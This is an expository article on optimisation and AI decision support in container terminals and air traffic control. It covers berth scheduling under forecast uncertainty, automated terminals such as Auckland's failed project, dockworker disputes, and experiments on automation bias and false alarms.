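Suppose ship A arrives at hour 0 and needs a berth for 10 hours, and ship B is forecast to arrive at hour 1 and needs the same berth for 2. If the terminal serves them in order of arrival, B waits 9 hours, until A leaves at hour 10. If it holds the berth for B instead, A waits 3 hours and B doesn't wait. An optimiser that minimises total waiting time and treats the forecast as certain will therefore leave the berth empty for the first hour while A waits.

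But if B arrives at hour 7, A waits until hour 9. First come, first served would have caused only 3 ship-hours of waiting, because B would have waited from hour 7 to hour 10.

| Plan | B arrives at hour 1 | B arrives at hour 7 |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 9 ship-hours | 3 ship-hours |
| Hold the berth for B | 3 ship-hours | 9 ship-hours |

If B arrives at hour *h*, holding the berth causes *h* + 2 hours of waiting and starting A causes 10 − *h*, so holding is better only if B arrives before hour 4. The forecast doesn't have to be exact, but an error of more than three hours makes the "optimal" plan the worse one.

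One remedy is to give the optimiser probabilities. If B will arrive at either hour 1 or hour 7, holding the berth has the lower expected cost when hour 1 is more likely. *A fast approximate column-and-constraint generation method for two-stage robust mixed-integer programs* (2025) applies a more cautious method to berths and cranes, minimising the worst-case cost. Here the two plans tie on that measure, because both cost 9 at worst. A compromise would be to hold the berth until hour 2 and then start A if B hasn't arrived. This costs 3 if B arrives at hour 1 and 7 if it arrives at hour 7. But if B arrives just after A has started, the compromise costs almost 12, more than either of the original plans. How good the compromise looks therefore depends on which arrival times the modeller includes.

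Real terminals have many ships, and the number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of ships. Much of the research that Xu and colleagues review uses metaheuristics, which search for a good plan without proving that it is the best. Many metaheuristics keep a set of candidate plans and can test each one against different arrival times, unloading times and crane breakdowns. Xu and colleagues complain that many studies use private data from a particular terminal, which makes methods hard to compare, and they propose a shared set of test problems.

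### Why planners overrule the software

A planner may have information that isn't in the model. If B's agent has just phoned to say the ship left its last port six hours late, the planner will start A at once, even though the screen still shows B arriving at hour 1. The planner may also have heard that no tug is free, or that a crane the software lists as available has been making a strange noise all morning.

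The planner may also disagree with the goal. The formula weights every ship-hour equally, but A is the bigger job and may well be the more expensive ship. If an hour of A's time costs three times as much as an hour of B's, both plans cost the same even when B arrives on time. A's owner may have a contract that guarantees a berth within a certain period, or A may miss the tide if it finishes three hours late. Programmers can add all of this to the model, but someone has to know these details and keep them up to date.

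Planners can be wrong too. They may favour the customer who complains most, or remember the one time B was late and forget the ten times it was punctual. They may also accept a bad plan out of automation bias, which the next section covers.

Terminals could find out fairly easily how often each of these happens. Once both ships have left, anyone can estimate what the rejected plan would have cost, as in the table above. As with SMART, this needs only a log of which advice planners accepted or rejected, and why. No one appears to have published such a comparison. An Aalborg University project on how Danish and Dutch ports adopt AI decision support is due to end this month, but its page lists no results.

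### Language models in the terminal office

Language models have been used in terminal work mainly for forecasting, paperwork and programming. In *Application of Large Language Models for Container Throughput Forecasting*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) gave a model a port's past container volumes and contextual information about the port, and it forecast volumes better than the competing methods they tested. Such a forecast could help a manager decide how many people to roster, but it doesn't determine where each container goes.

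DP World also uses AI agents based on OpenAI's reasoning models for office work. According to Dutta, an agent receives a broad task and works through it using other software, under human supervision. Port Economics, Management and Policy warns that it can be unclear who has authority over such agents' decisions, and that an organisation that leaves its analysis to predictive AI may lose the expertise to do it itself.

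A more ambitious use is to have a language model write the software that dispatches vehicles. The software has to time arrivals so that vehicles don't queue at the crane or leave it idle. The best way to do this depends on the terminal's roads, fleet and local rules, so specialists have to adapt the software to each terminal. Checking and correcting the software by hand can take weeks or months, according to *PortAgent* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025).

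PortAgent does this with one language model in four roles. It receives a map of the terminal, a list of vehicles and tasks, and the local rules in ordinary language. The model first looks up similar examples, then describes the terminal as an optimisation problem, writes the program, and runs it in an isolated test environment, using any error messages to try again. In tests on unfamiliar scenarios, it succeeded 87 to 100 percent of the time and took 83 seconds on average.

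These tests give little evidence of how the vehicles would perform in a live terminal. The checking step looks for code that is badly formed or crashes, but a program can run without errors and still leave out a rule, such as one giving loaded vehicles priority at a crossing. PortAgent also adds its solved cases to the examples it learns from, so an unnoticed mistake could spread to the next terminal.

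Hu and colleagues conclude that terminals won't need specialists, because the users' expertise made no statistically significant difference to the results. But the test may have been too small to detect a difference. Someone who knows the terminal would still have to notice the missing rule before a vehicle reaches the crossing.

### Automated terminals: the evidence so far

Most of the evidence on productivity concerns terminals where machines also carry out the plan. *Container Port Automation*, a 2021 study by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank at the OECD, counted 53 terminals with some automation, about 4 percent of the world's container capacity, Freight News reported. The study found them no more productive than conventional terminals, and concluded that a port's organisation, specialisation, location and size mattered more than automation. It also found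 no compelling case for automation on handling costs or safety, according to WorldCargo News' *Port automation ‘not entirely convincing’, says report*.

Such comparisons have a weakness, because terminals don't automate at random. An operator with expensive labour or no room to expand has more reason to automate, and might have done even worse with conventional machines. Comparing the same terminal before and after automation would help, but few operators have published such a comparison.

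*Port Infrastructure* (2024), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found too few studies and too little data to draw broad conclusions about the effects of automation, so it relied on interviews with 34 ports, terminal operators, unions and other organisations. Most of those interviewed said software and automated gates had improved performance, but they disagreed about automated cranes and vehicles. Two operators said their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years, which they hadn't expected. Another said automation had doubled its terminal's capacity and made it the most productive in the country, though the machines broke down more often.

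Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of performance. Automated cranes can stack containers closer together, so a terminal can hold more of them even if each crane works more slowly. Slower cranes are worth accepting if a port has no spare land, but not if it has plenty.

The cost also limits which terminals can benefit. One person GAO interviewed estimated that a terminal needs to handle at least 2.5 to 3 million TEU (twenty-foot equivalent units, so a 40-foot container counts as two) a year to have a chance of earning back its investment. A few US ports and operators put the payback time at 10 to 20 years or more, by which time the equipment may be worn out. Planning software needs much less investment, which may be one reason it has spread further. By June 2023, five of the ten largest US container ports had AI or machine learning in at least one terminal, while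 only one had driverless guided vehicles. Among ten large foreign ports, all ten had AI or machine learning and seven had driverless guided vehicles.

Those foreign ports included Singapore, Shanghai and Qingdao, whose newer terminals might be expected to do better than those studied in 2021. Qingdao's operator has announced a record of about 60 containers per crane per hour, twice the rate in the example above. But it set that record on a single ship, so the figure doesn't show how fast the terminal usually works. Singapore's automated port at Tuas had handled 10 million TEU by early 2025. That shows an automated port can work on a large scale, but not whether it causes fewer delays or injuries than the terminals it is replacing. Tuas is also easier to automate than many ports, because much of Singapore's cargo moves from one ship to another rather than onto trucks and trains.

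None of these ports appears to have published a before-and-after comparison that outsiders could check. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Container Terminal Automation* calls the effects of automation "not yet fully understood".

### Injuries and near misses

The argument that automation makes terminals safer is mostly convincing. Automated terminals fence off much of the yard, which keeps people away from heavy machines that could crush them. One operator told GAO that its terminal used to have two or three injuries a month, some of which were fatal over the years, and had none in the months after it adopted automated yard cranes.

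Three months without an injury is unlikely to be luck, because at an average of 2.5 injuries a month it would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. But this is one operator's account of its own terminal, and it doesn't show whether the remaining work became safer. If a terminal halves the hours people spend near machines and injuries also halve, fewer people get hurt, but each remaining hour is as dangerous as before. To show whether the work became safer, terminals would have to report injuries per hour worked as well as the total.

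They would also have to include the people who repair the machines. Automated equipment can't handle every unexpected event, and when a crane stops, someone may have to go inside the fence. A near miss there, such as a vehicle starting to move near a mechanic, would be an early sign of trouble. There don't seem to be any published figures comparing near misses at automated and conventional terminals.

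### What went wrong in Auckland

In 2016, Ports of Auckland decided to automate part of its Fergusson container terminal with driverless straddle carriers, tall vehicles that lift a container between their legs, carry it across the yard and stack it. People would still drive the carriers under the quay cranes. The port wanted to raise its capacity from 900,000 TEU a year to at least 1.6 million without using more land, and expected to finish by early 2020. It cancelled the project in June 2022, and chief executive Roger Gray told 1News, "We just couldn't make it work" (*$65m down the drain as Auckland Port ditches automation project*, 2022).

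*Lessons in Failure* (Haworth and Smith, 2023) gives the most detailed account. The dockers' section of the International Transport Workers' Federation, which had opposed the project, commissioned the report, so its interpretation calls for some caution. However, it quotes the port's annual reports and an independent review by Mark Binns, an infrastructure expert.

The automated carriers served their first ships in 2020. In the nine months to March 2021, they handled around 50,000 containers, while the whole port handled about 650,000. They had about a third of the terminal and handled 8 percent of the port's containers, or perhaps 12 percent if the port's total counts twenty-foot equivalents (TEU) rather than containers. In November 2020, one carrier failed to make a turn, toppled over a concrete barrier and hit a container. In June 2021, a software fault caused another to knock the container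 it was carrying into others. The carriers injured nobody, but drivers were afraid to work near them, and the port suspended the project after the second incident.

The port's annual volume fell by 17 percent between 2018 and 2022, from 974,000 to 812,000 TEU. More than half of this loss came before the automated carriers had served any ships. The port blamed construction work, which took away about a fifth of the terminal's capacity in 2018. The pandemic followed in 2020. So the software can't explain the whole decline, much of which came from rebuilding the terminal while it was still in use.

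Injuries that kept people off work tripled between 2018 and 2021, and three workers died in four years. Automated machines didn't cause the deaths directly. Haworth and Smith argue that managers pushed drivers in the crowded manual yard to work faster to make up for the automated one. This is plausible for the later years, but the first death was in 2018, before the automated carriers were working, so they can't have caused the pressure then, though construction may have. A terminal that counted only injuries involving automated machines would have recorded none and missed the harm in the manual yard.

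Binns mostly blamed the managers and the board. The review found that the business case was inadequate and that senior managers had little part in buying the software, according to The Maritime Executive's *Review Finds Missteps in Failed Auckland Terminal Automation Project* (2022). The project team lacked enough experienced people from the terminal. Someone also made the acceptance tests easier to pass, and Binns couldn't establish why. The review also found that the port had not obtained guarantees of the software's performance, according to an article on Cubic that gives Gibson's side. Gibson rejects the review's conclusions. Gibson and the former chair, Liz Coutts, maintain that the project could have succeeded without the pandemic and the workers' attitude.

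Port Technology's *Ports of Auckland posts loss following scrapped automation works* reported that the port kept the new wharf and cranes but wrote off NZ$63.1 million and made a loss of NZ$10.3 million that year. Daily Cargo News reported that finishing the project would have needed significant further investment, according to two independent assessments.

### The dockworkers' case and the operators' reply

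Dockworkers' main objection to automation is job loss. A 2022 study for the US West Coast dockworkers' union concluded that automation at two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had eliminated nearly 5 percent of about 13,000 jobs, according to SupplyChainBrain. That would be about 600 jobs, a number that Harold Daggett, who leads the East Coast union, has also used in speeches.

Operators reply that a more efficient terminal attracts more cargo and therefore needs more people. One operator, which had built an automated terminal on new land, told GAO that it had added hundreds of jobs. Another, which had rebuilt its existing terminals, acknowledged that dockworkers' jobs had disappeared, though it had created more skilled ones. Both accounts can be true because the effect on jobs depends on whether the terminal grows. A port may also grow by taking cargo from another, and counting jobs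 at a single terminal wouldn't show any losses elsewhere.

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts went on strike for three days in 2024, largely over pay and automation, and later approved a six-year compromise agreement with their employers with nearly 99 percent of the vote (Fortune, 2025). Employers maintained throughout the talks that ports need modern technology for efficiency, capacity and growth, according to gCaptain's *ILA-USMX master contract agreement signing March 11*.

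The *Master Contract* signed by USMX, an employers' alliance, runs until 30 September 2030. It bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes and fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It allows new remotely operated yard cranes, but requires at least one operator per crane whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. An employer can therefore move a yard crane operator from the cab to an office, but can't save money by having that person run more than one crane during those periods.

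The contract also covers software. Before buying any technology that would change jobs or reduce working hours, an employer must notify the union and negotiate locally for up to 120 days. If they can't agree, the matter goes to a joint committee and then arbitration, and the whole process can take seven months or more. Both sides can agree to skip these steps for minor technology that doesn't affect jobs. A berth optimiser that only helps a planner compare options might qualify for this exemption, but one that did most of a planning clerk's work would not. After installation, the union can demand an independent audit, and an employer that has broken the rules must pay $10,000 a day.

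Australian dockworkers are now making a similar case against AI in offices. The Maritime Union of Australia says DP World's plans for automated trucks and other AI could threaten up to 1,000 jobs, about 60 percent of the company's dockworkers there, according to The Maritime Executive's *Australian Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront* (July 2026). The union says DP World is also testing software to draw up the work schedules that administrative staff normally prepare. It wants a 28-hour week without loss of pay for members whose jobs are at risk, but cannot legally strike until its contract expires in 2028.

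A report for the union argues that dockworkers' share of the company's Australian revenue has fallen from about half to a third since 2019. This supports the union's complaint that dockworkers haven't received much of the growth in revenue, but it doesn't necessarily mean that they earn less. The share would fall by the same amount if revenue grew by half and the wage bill stayed the same.

Dutta says in general terms that automation frees people from repetitive and dangerous tasks and turns manual workers into supervisors. The new jobs are attractive for those who get them, but if one supervisor can watch several machines, there won't be enough of these jobs for everyone unless the terminal grows a great deal or a contract requires one person per machine.

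## Do people accept wrong advice?

Experiments since the 1990s suggest that professionals sometimes accept wrong advice, and that they find a poor plan more attractive when software proposes it first. Several of these experiments also found that people did better with the software when its advice was good.

People can act on a wrong recommendation, such as a turn towards another aircraft, which researchers call an error of commission. They can also overlook something because the software didn't flag it, such as a conflict it failed to predict, which is an error of omission. Researchers often attribute omissions to complacency, which means checking a tool too little because it has worked well so far.

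### How a suggestion changes what people check

A recommendation gives people an option before they have studied the situation. *AI guardrails for human use*, a policy statement from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, says that people tend to anchor on an AI system's recommendation and then gather information for or against it.

People can examine a recommendation with some care and still accept a poor one. Suppose software recommends that a flight pass to the east of a storm. The pilot checks the fuel, winds and turbulence along that route, finds nothing wrong and accepts the recommendation. The checks were sensible, but the pilot never found out that the western route was safer.

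### Thirty pilots and a line of storms

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) reported the classic test in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. They gave 30 airline pilots four cases in which bad weather lay ahead of a flight that had just taken off. The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. They spent about half of a three-hour session learning the software.

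The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions. In the first, pilots drew their own routes and the computer filled in details such as fuel and arrival times. In the second, they could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The third had both features and also displayed a suggested route at the start of each case. All three gave access to the same weather data.

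The third case was designed so that the computer would give poor advice. For a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, it automatically suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms. The software treated the weather forecast as certain, so it ignored the chance that the storms would grow and close the gap, as summer storms in Texas often do. A route further west was better.

| Version | Pilots who chose the poor eastern route | Pilots who worked out routes in more than one direction |
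|---|---|---|
| Draw your own | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Suggestion on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic suggestion | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The difference between four pilots and one may be due to chance, because each group had only ten pilots. Layton and colleagues give no significance test for it. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large would occur about 30 percent of the time if the versions had no effect.

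The first case provides firmer statistics. The computer suggested passing just north of a storm, and 18 of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions chose that route. Only two of the ten who drew their own route did, while six kept further away from the storm. This difference was very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.004). But the suggested route was reasonable, so the first case shows that suggestions change what pilots choose, but not that they do harm. The evidence of harm comes from only a handful of pilots in the third case.

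### Why pilots took the poor route

In the first case, none of the 20 pilots with access to suggestions worked out routes on both sides of the storm, compared with four of the ten who drew their own routes. This partly fits the explanation that pilots trusted the computer and stopped looking for alternatives.

It doesn't fit the third case. Nine of the ten pilots who received an automatic suggestion explored more than one direction, more than in any other group, although the computer had drawn one of the routes for them. Several then rejected the western route because the forecast showed moderate turbulence in its last third. Seeing no other option, they went back to the eastern route without considering how the storms beside it might develop. One said afterwards that he would prefer the western route. The suggested route had become the default, so these pilots rejected the alternative over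 a single fault but judged the default much less strictly.

Layton and colleagues think "overreliance" is too shallow a label for this, and they look instead at what each version led pilots to see. In the first case, pilots drawing their own route had to choose it one leg at a time. At one waypoint they could turn towards their destination or stay north of the storm for longer. They zoomed in on the map to decide and saw how close the shorter leg came to the storm, and some wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved. The pilots given a finished route had the same data but less reason to look at it closely, and they mostly viewed the route on the national map, where it seemed fine.

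The researchers had made a similar mistake. They expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they didn't realise until they saw the results that this would matter in the first case. The pilots' performance showed no apparent relationship to how much flying they had done, though with only 30 pilots, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from experience.

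Drawing a route by hand also had risks. One pilot chose the eastern route in the third case without any suggestion, because he picked each waypoint separately and never compared the two directions as a whole. Another went all the way around the storms to the east and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route needed.

In the second case, the suggestions helped. Four of the ten pilots who drew their own route went south of a storm, into a headwind, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3 percent more fuel. Three pilots in that group had never looked at the winds. Of the 20 who could get suggestions, 19 took the faster northern route.

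In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith et al. (1997) drew on results from the 30 pilots and from 27 airline dispatchers who later took the same test. The researchers concluded that an early recommendation influences how people assess the situation and evaluate the alternatives, and that a poor one can strongly push them towards a poor decision. Dispatchers' work is closer to that of the facility managers who receive SMART's recommendations than to a radar controller's, so the findings probably apply better to flow management than to keeping aircraft apart.

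### When the software misses a conflict

The best-known experiments with controllers test software that predicts conflicts but leaves the controller to resolve them. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in simulated airspace where pilots chose their own routes. When the software was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment, the software was sometimes inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without the software.

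This result is consistent with complacency. A controller without a conflict detector has to check every pair of aircraft that might meet, while one with a detector can wait for it to flag them. But the finding concerns a single conflict, so it can't show how many conflicts controllers would miss over a whole shift, or whether the ones they caught thanks to the software would outweigh the ones they missed.

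Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable software than without it. The controllers' performance fell significantly when the software was imperfect. It tended to be worse when the software missed conflicts than when it raised false alarms, but this difference was marginal.

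The pair published another paper on controllers and imperfect software in 2010, quite possibly about the same experiment. An FAA review by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), *Separation Management*, lists its results for certified controllers as effect sizes. The measure is Cohen's *d*, the difference between average performance with and without the software, divided by the standard deviation:

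*d* = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) / *s*

Here *M*₁ is the average with the software, *M*₀ the average without it and *s* the standard deviation. A *d* of 0.2 is usually considered small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

One version of the software missed a third of the conflicts but never raised a false alarm. Controllers did about as well with it as without it (*d* = 0.07). Another version caught every conflict, but a quarter of its alerts were false. Controllers did moderately better with this version than without it (*d* = 0.49). If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen score with the first version would be higher than one without software about 52 percent of the time. For the second version, the figure is about 64 percent.

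So imperfect software can be worse than reliable software but no worse than having none. The 2007 and 2010 results are compatible because they make different comparisons. Average performance can also stay the same while people catch different conflicts. If controllers using the first version found more of the conflicts it flagged but fewer of those it missed, the two effects could cancel out and give a *d* near zero.

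Novices show a similar weakness. General Aviation News (2009) reported an experiment in which Sethumadhavan trained 72 people on a simple air traffic control simulator with four levels of automation. When the automation failed, those who had been using more of it were worse at detecting collisions.

### Too busy to check

People need time to check advice, but advice is most useful when time is short. Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis studied this conflict in *Traffic Flow Management Tools* (2017), using 16 volunteers from an FAA research centre who had no experience of flow management. The volunteers rerouted aircraft around severe weather by choosing the route with the highest score, which depended on weather, delay and congestion in two areas. They also had to monitor the airspace and answer messages, and the researchers varied the workload from these extra tasks.

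An unreliable tool did little harm when the volunteers had little else to do, because they had time to compare the other routes and find a better one. When they were busy, they relied on the tool more, and a poor tool hurt their results. A tool might therefore look safe in a quiet trial but cause mistakes during a storm, when its users are busier, even if it is equally accurate in both.

Half of the volunteers had also learned how the tool produced its recommendations and when it was likely to be wrong. This training made no difference when they were less busy, but under heavy workload they did better than the others, probably because they knew which recommendations needed checking. The volunteers were beginners at a simplified task, so the size of these effects may be different for flow management staff.

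### Fewer errors, but in different places

Software can reduce the number of errors and still make the worst ones more common. Suppose that people working alone get 1.5 percent of decisions wrong, and that they then receive software whose advice is wrong 2 percent of the time. If they accept all of the right advice and half of the wrong advice, and decide correctly whenever they reject wrong advice, their error rate falls to 1 percent.

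In 10,000 decisions, people alone would make 150 errors. With the software, they would receive 200 pieces of wrong advice and accept 100 of them, so errors would fall by a third, from 1.5 to 1 percent. The combination is more accurate than either alone, even though the software is less accurate than the people. Under these assumptions, the software reduces errors as long as people accept less than 75 percent of the wrong advice.

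These assumptions are generous, especially the one that people never reject right advice. If they rejected 1 percent of it and got half of those decisions wrong, they would make another 49 errors, which would cancel nearly all the gain.

The total also leaves out which decisions go wrong. Suppose 9,600 of the decisions are routine and 400 are unusual, for example because a storm is growing faster than forecast. The software is always right in the routine cases and wrong in half of the unusual ones. People working alone make 130 of their 150 errors in routine cases, mostly slips, and 20 in the unusual ones, where they pay close attention.

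| | Routine cases (9,600) | Unusual cases (400) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors without software | 130 | 20 | 150 |
| Errors with software | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The software has removed every routine error, but there are now five times as many errors in the unusual cases, where human judgement used to be the safeguard. If an unusual error does *w* times as much harm as a routine one, the total harm is 130 + 20*w* without the software and 100*w* with it. The software therefore increases total harm if *w* is more than about 1.6.

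The split between routine and unusual cases is invented, and a different split could remove the problem. If people working alone had made 100 of their 150 errors in the unusual cases, the software would have removed the other 50 and added none. The danger comes from software that fails where people would have succeeded. A tester would have to compare people and software on the same cases to find out whether that happens, because overall accuracy doesn't show whether their mistakes overlap.

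The pilots in Layton and colleagues' study showed roughly this pattern on a very small scale. In the second case, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose the slower southern route, while none of those who got an automatic suggestion did. In the third case, one pilot in the first group and four in the second chose the poor eastern route. Across both cases, the first group made five poor choices and the second made four, but the suggestions had shifted them from a case where a poor choice mostly wasted fuel and time to one where safety was a bigger concern.

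### The evidence that imperfect advice still helps

Rein and colleagues' review is the strongest evidence against a pessimistic interpretation of these experiments. It combined 34 comparisons from 12 studies of people working with and without imperfect automation. Ten of the 12 studies found no harm to performance in any comparison. More reliable automation was associated with larger benefits (*r* = 0.49), and the fitted line crossed from harm to benefit at 65 percent reliability. Most software considered for control rooms should be right more often than that.

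However, the 65 percent crossover point is a rough estimate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 39 to 72 percent. The two studies that found harm came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and without them there would be no crossover point. The review also covered tasks as different as baggage screening and driving. Five of the studies tested only students, and a sixth tested student pilots. Rovira and Parasuraman's study is the only one listed as testing certified controllers.

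It is also hard to say whether a real tool passes the 65 percent mark. Rein and colleagues tested the FAA's own conflict-prediction software. It passed comfortably when they counted all the harmless pairs of aircraft it correctly ignored, and failed when they counted none. Since most pairs of aircraft never come near each other, almost any conflict detector can look accurate when all the harmless pairs are counted.

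In both studies that found harm, the automation helped with a secondary task while participants were busy with a more important one, such as flying a simulated aircraft. This fits Woroch and colleagues' results. In the studies where the aided task was the main or only one, participants did no worse on average with help. A tool may therefore be less risky when consulting it is the controller's main task than when the controller glances at it while talking to six pilots.

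Controllers can also be demanding judges of software, as they were when they watched Hawk and Falcon at work. But they were there to comment on it and weren't responsible for the traffic. They may scrutinize software less closely when they have aircraft to separate and it has been right all morning.

Laboratory experiments may underestimate how often people accept wrong advice. An experimenter has only a few hours with each participant, so the software has to fail often. It failed in one of four cases for Layton and colleagues, and in a quarter to a third of cases for Rovira and Parasuraman. People who see that many mistakes have good reason to stay alert. Someone whose software errs once in 50 recommendations gets much less practice at catching errors. However, working controllers train on their tools for longer than experiment participants do, and may learn where the tools tend to fail.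 An experiment could test which effect is stronger by giving controllers a tool for several months, training half of them to check it routinely, and then planting a few errors.

### Little evidence from real control rooms

There seems to be no published figure for how often controllers, VTS operators or terminal planners accept wrong advice in live operations. The nearest evidence comes from Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), who tried to explain in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management* why aircraft had lost separation in Swedish airspace in 2011 and 2012 although the conflict detection tool was working as designed. They suggest that controllers may have to trade off looking for conflicts themselves against examining the ones the tool presents.

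If so, even correct warnings leave controllers less time for other aircraft. A controller who spends 20 seconds of each minute on flagged pairs has 40 seconds left for all the other aircraft, including any in a conflict the tool hasn't flagged yet. Missing that conflict would be an error of omission, but it wouldn't require misplaced trust, because the controller might know the tool is incomplete and still run out of time. Lundberg and colleagues offer this trade-off as a possibility and describe the issue as far from resolved.

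Recent work with professionals has mostly not tested whether they accept wrong advice. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) describes a European project in which licensed pilots and controllers tried AI prototypes in simulators. One prototype helps a crew choose a new destination when weather closes the original airport, a task close to the one Layton and colleagues studied three decades earlier. The paper turns human factors research into 165 design requirements and tests whether design teams find them useful, rather than whether a crew would accept a badly chosen airport.

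Neither the Antwerp survey of mariners nor Fujitsu's trials in Tokyo Bay measured how people respond to wrong advice. The same gap exists in air traffic control, partly because few controllers in live service receive recommendations. Flow management and terminal planning are better places to study responses to wrong advice, because staff there already accept or reject complete plans.

Measuring how often staff accept wrong recommendations would take a lot of data. If 2 percent of recommendations are wrong, a log of 1,000 contains about 20 wrong ones. If staff accepted ten of those, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 27 to 73 percent. If the log contained 10,000 recommendations and staff accepted 100 of the 200 wrong ones, the range would narrow to 43 to 57 percent. A busy terminal could log 10,000 vehicle dispatch recommendations within months, but logging that many berth plans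 might take years.

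## Why do people miss or dismiss correct warnings?

People may not notice a correct warning, or may decide it doesn't matter. One reason is that real conflicts are rare, so most alarms can be false even if the software is accurate. After enough false alarms, people may respond slowly to a true one or ignore it, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

### Why an accurate alarm is usually false

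Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is a real conflict, and an alarm sounds in 99 percent of conflicts and 1 percent of safe encounters. Among 100,000 encounters there are 100 conflicts, and 99 of them set off the alarm. The other 99,900 encounters are safe, but 999 of them also set it off. So only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, or about 9 percent.

If *p* is the share of encounters that are conflicts, *h* the share of conflicts that set off the alarm, and *f* the share of safe encounters that do, the share of alarms that are real is

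*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Catching the last 1 percent of conflicts would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 9.0 to 9.1 percent. Reducing false alarms helps far more. If the alarm sounded in 0.1 percent of safe encounters instead of 1 percent, about half of all alarms would be real. But if conflicts were ten times rarer, at one in 10,000 encounters, and the false alarm rate stayed at 1 percent, only about 1 percent of alarms would be real.

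A controller who ignored every alarm in the first example would be right ten times out of eleven, but would also ignore 99 conflicts.

### Early warnings and false alarms

Designers can reduce false alarms by waiting until the forecast is more certain, but this leaves less time to act. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, put the minimum time needed at about 20 seconds. The radio exchange takes about 11 seconds on average, and an aircraft that is about to land needs another 10 to 12 seconds to level off and start climbing.

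To see the trade-off, suppose software flags any two aircraft it expects to pass within 5 miles of each other. The errors in its predicted distances follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.5 miles for forecasts two minutes ahead and 2 miles for forecasts eight minutes ahead. The table shows how often it would flag a pair that will actually pass 4 miles apart, which is a conflict, and a pair that will pass 7 miles apart, which is not.

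| Forecast | Flags pairs predicted to pass within | Conflicts flagged (4 miles) | Safe pairs flagged (7 miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes ahead | 5 miles | 98% | Almost none |
| 8 minutes ahead | 5 miles | 69% | 16% |
| 8 minutes ahead | 8 miles | 98% | 69% |

An eight-minute alarm can detect as many conflicts as the two-minute alarm only if it also flags most of the safe pairs of aircraft. Waiting can also prevent a false alarm when one aircraft is about to turn away but the software lacks that information.

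Designers usually accept many false alarms because a missed conflict can kill people. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a laboratory study, partly supports this choice. Participants did better with a system that produced four false alarms for every missed event, and the study concluded that systems prone to misses hurt performance. But the arithmetic example above has 999 false alarms for one missed conflict, so the experiment provides little evidence about such alarms.

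US controllers near airports use a warning system called Conflict Alert. According to Tang, in *Tactical Separation and Safety Alerting System for Terminal Airspace*, it warns when aircraft are about to come within 1.2 miles and 375 feet of each other in most of this airspace, and within 0.5 miles and 275 feet close to the runway. These distances are much smaller than the usual minimum separation there, which is 3 miles or 1,000 feet. Even so, Tang found that 85 percent of the system's alerts in recorded traffic were false.

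Tang's own prototype, built at NASA, also takes account of planned routes and turns. Only 8 percent of its separation alerts were false. That figure comes from recorded simulations and a different type of alert, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. But when Tang ran both systems on the same real traffic, the prototype avoided Conflict Alert's false alarms.

### Switching the warnings off

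Controllers can suppress a single alert, and managers can suppress alerts in a whole area, such as a military training zone. This makes sense if the alerts there are nearly always false, but Allendoerfer and colleagues point out that a suppressed alert may not come back if the situation gets worse. They also mention an accident investigation that found someone had muffled a tower's low-altitude alarm with paper and masking tape.

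Some air navigation providers have switched off their safety systems completely because of unnecessary alerts, according to IFATCA (2025), the international controllers' federation. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of upper airspace over West Africa, warns that controllers may start to disregard the system's alerts if false conflict alarms are frequent and sound the same as other alarms. Warnings can also be unavailable for reasons unrelated to false alarms. On the night of the 2002 Überlingen mid-air collision, maintenance had disabled a visual conflict warning.

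### Do false alarms make controllers ignore true ones?

After a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna, FAA managers asked in 2006 for a study of controllers' alerts. By then, US accident investigators had examined 11 accidents in which controllers didn't notice a conflict or low-altitude warning or didn't respond to it properly.

Allendoerfer and colleagues collected radar data and radio recordings for 607 conflict alerts from 22 facilities. Controllers did not respond to 62 percent of the alerts in en route centres and 44 percent of those near airports, but none of the alerts ended in an operational error, the FAA's term for a loss of separation caused by a controller. Many involved flights with special arrangements, such as military aircraft flying close together on purpose. In a larger sample, 31 percent of alerts in en route centres lasted only one radar update, too short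 for any response to have ended them.

In two thirds of the cases where controllers responded, they did so before the alert. When they responded after it, they typically took about 88 seconds to give an instruction. Allendoerfer and colleagues interpret this delay as a sign that controllers were watching how the situation developed. A slow response therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a controller overlooked the alert.

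The researchers estimated that between 81 and 87 percent of conflict alerts gave controllers no useful information, and they urged the FAA to make reducing these alerts a top priority. They feared that so many unnecessary alerts would desensitise controllers, but their evidence came mostly from other fields. In one study they cite, anaesthetists responded to only 3.4 percent of operating room alarms. Their own data included no case in which a controller ignored an alert and an operational error followed, so it couldn't settle the question.

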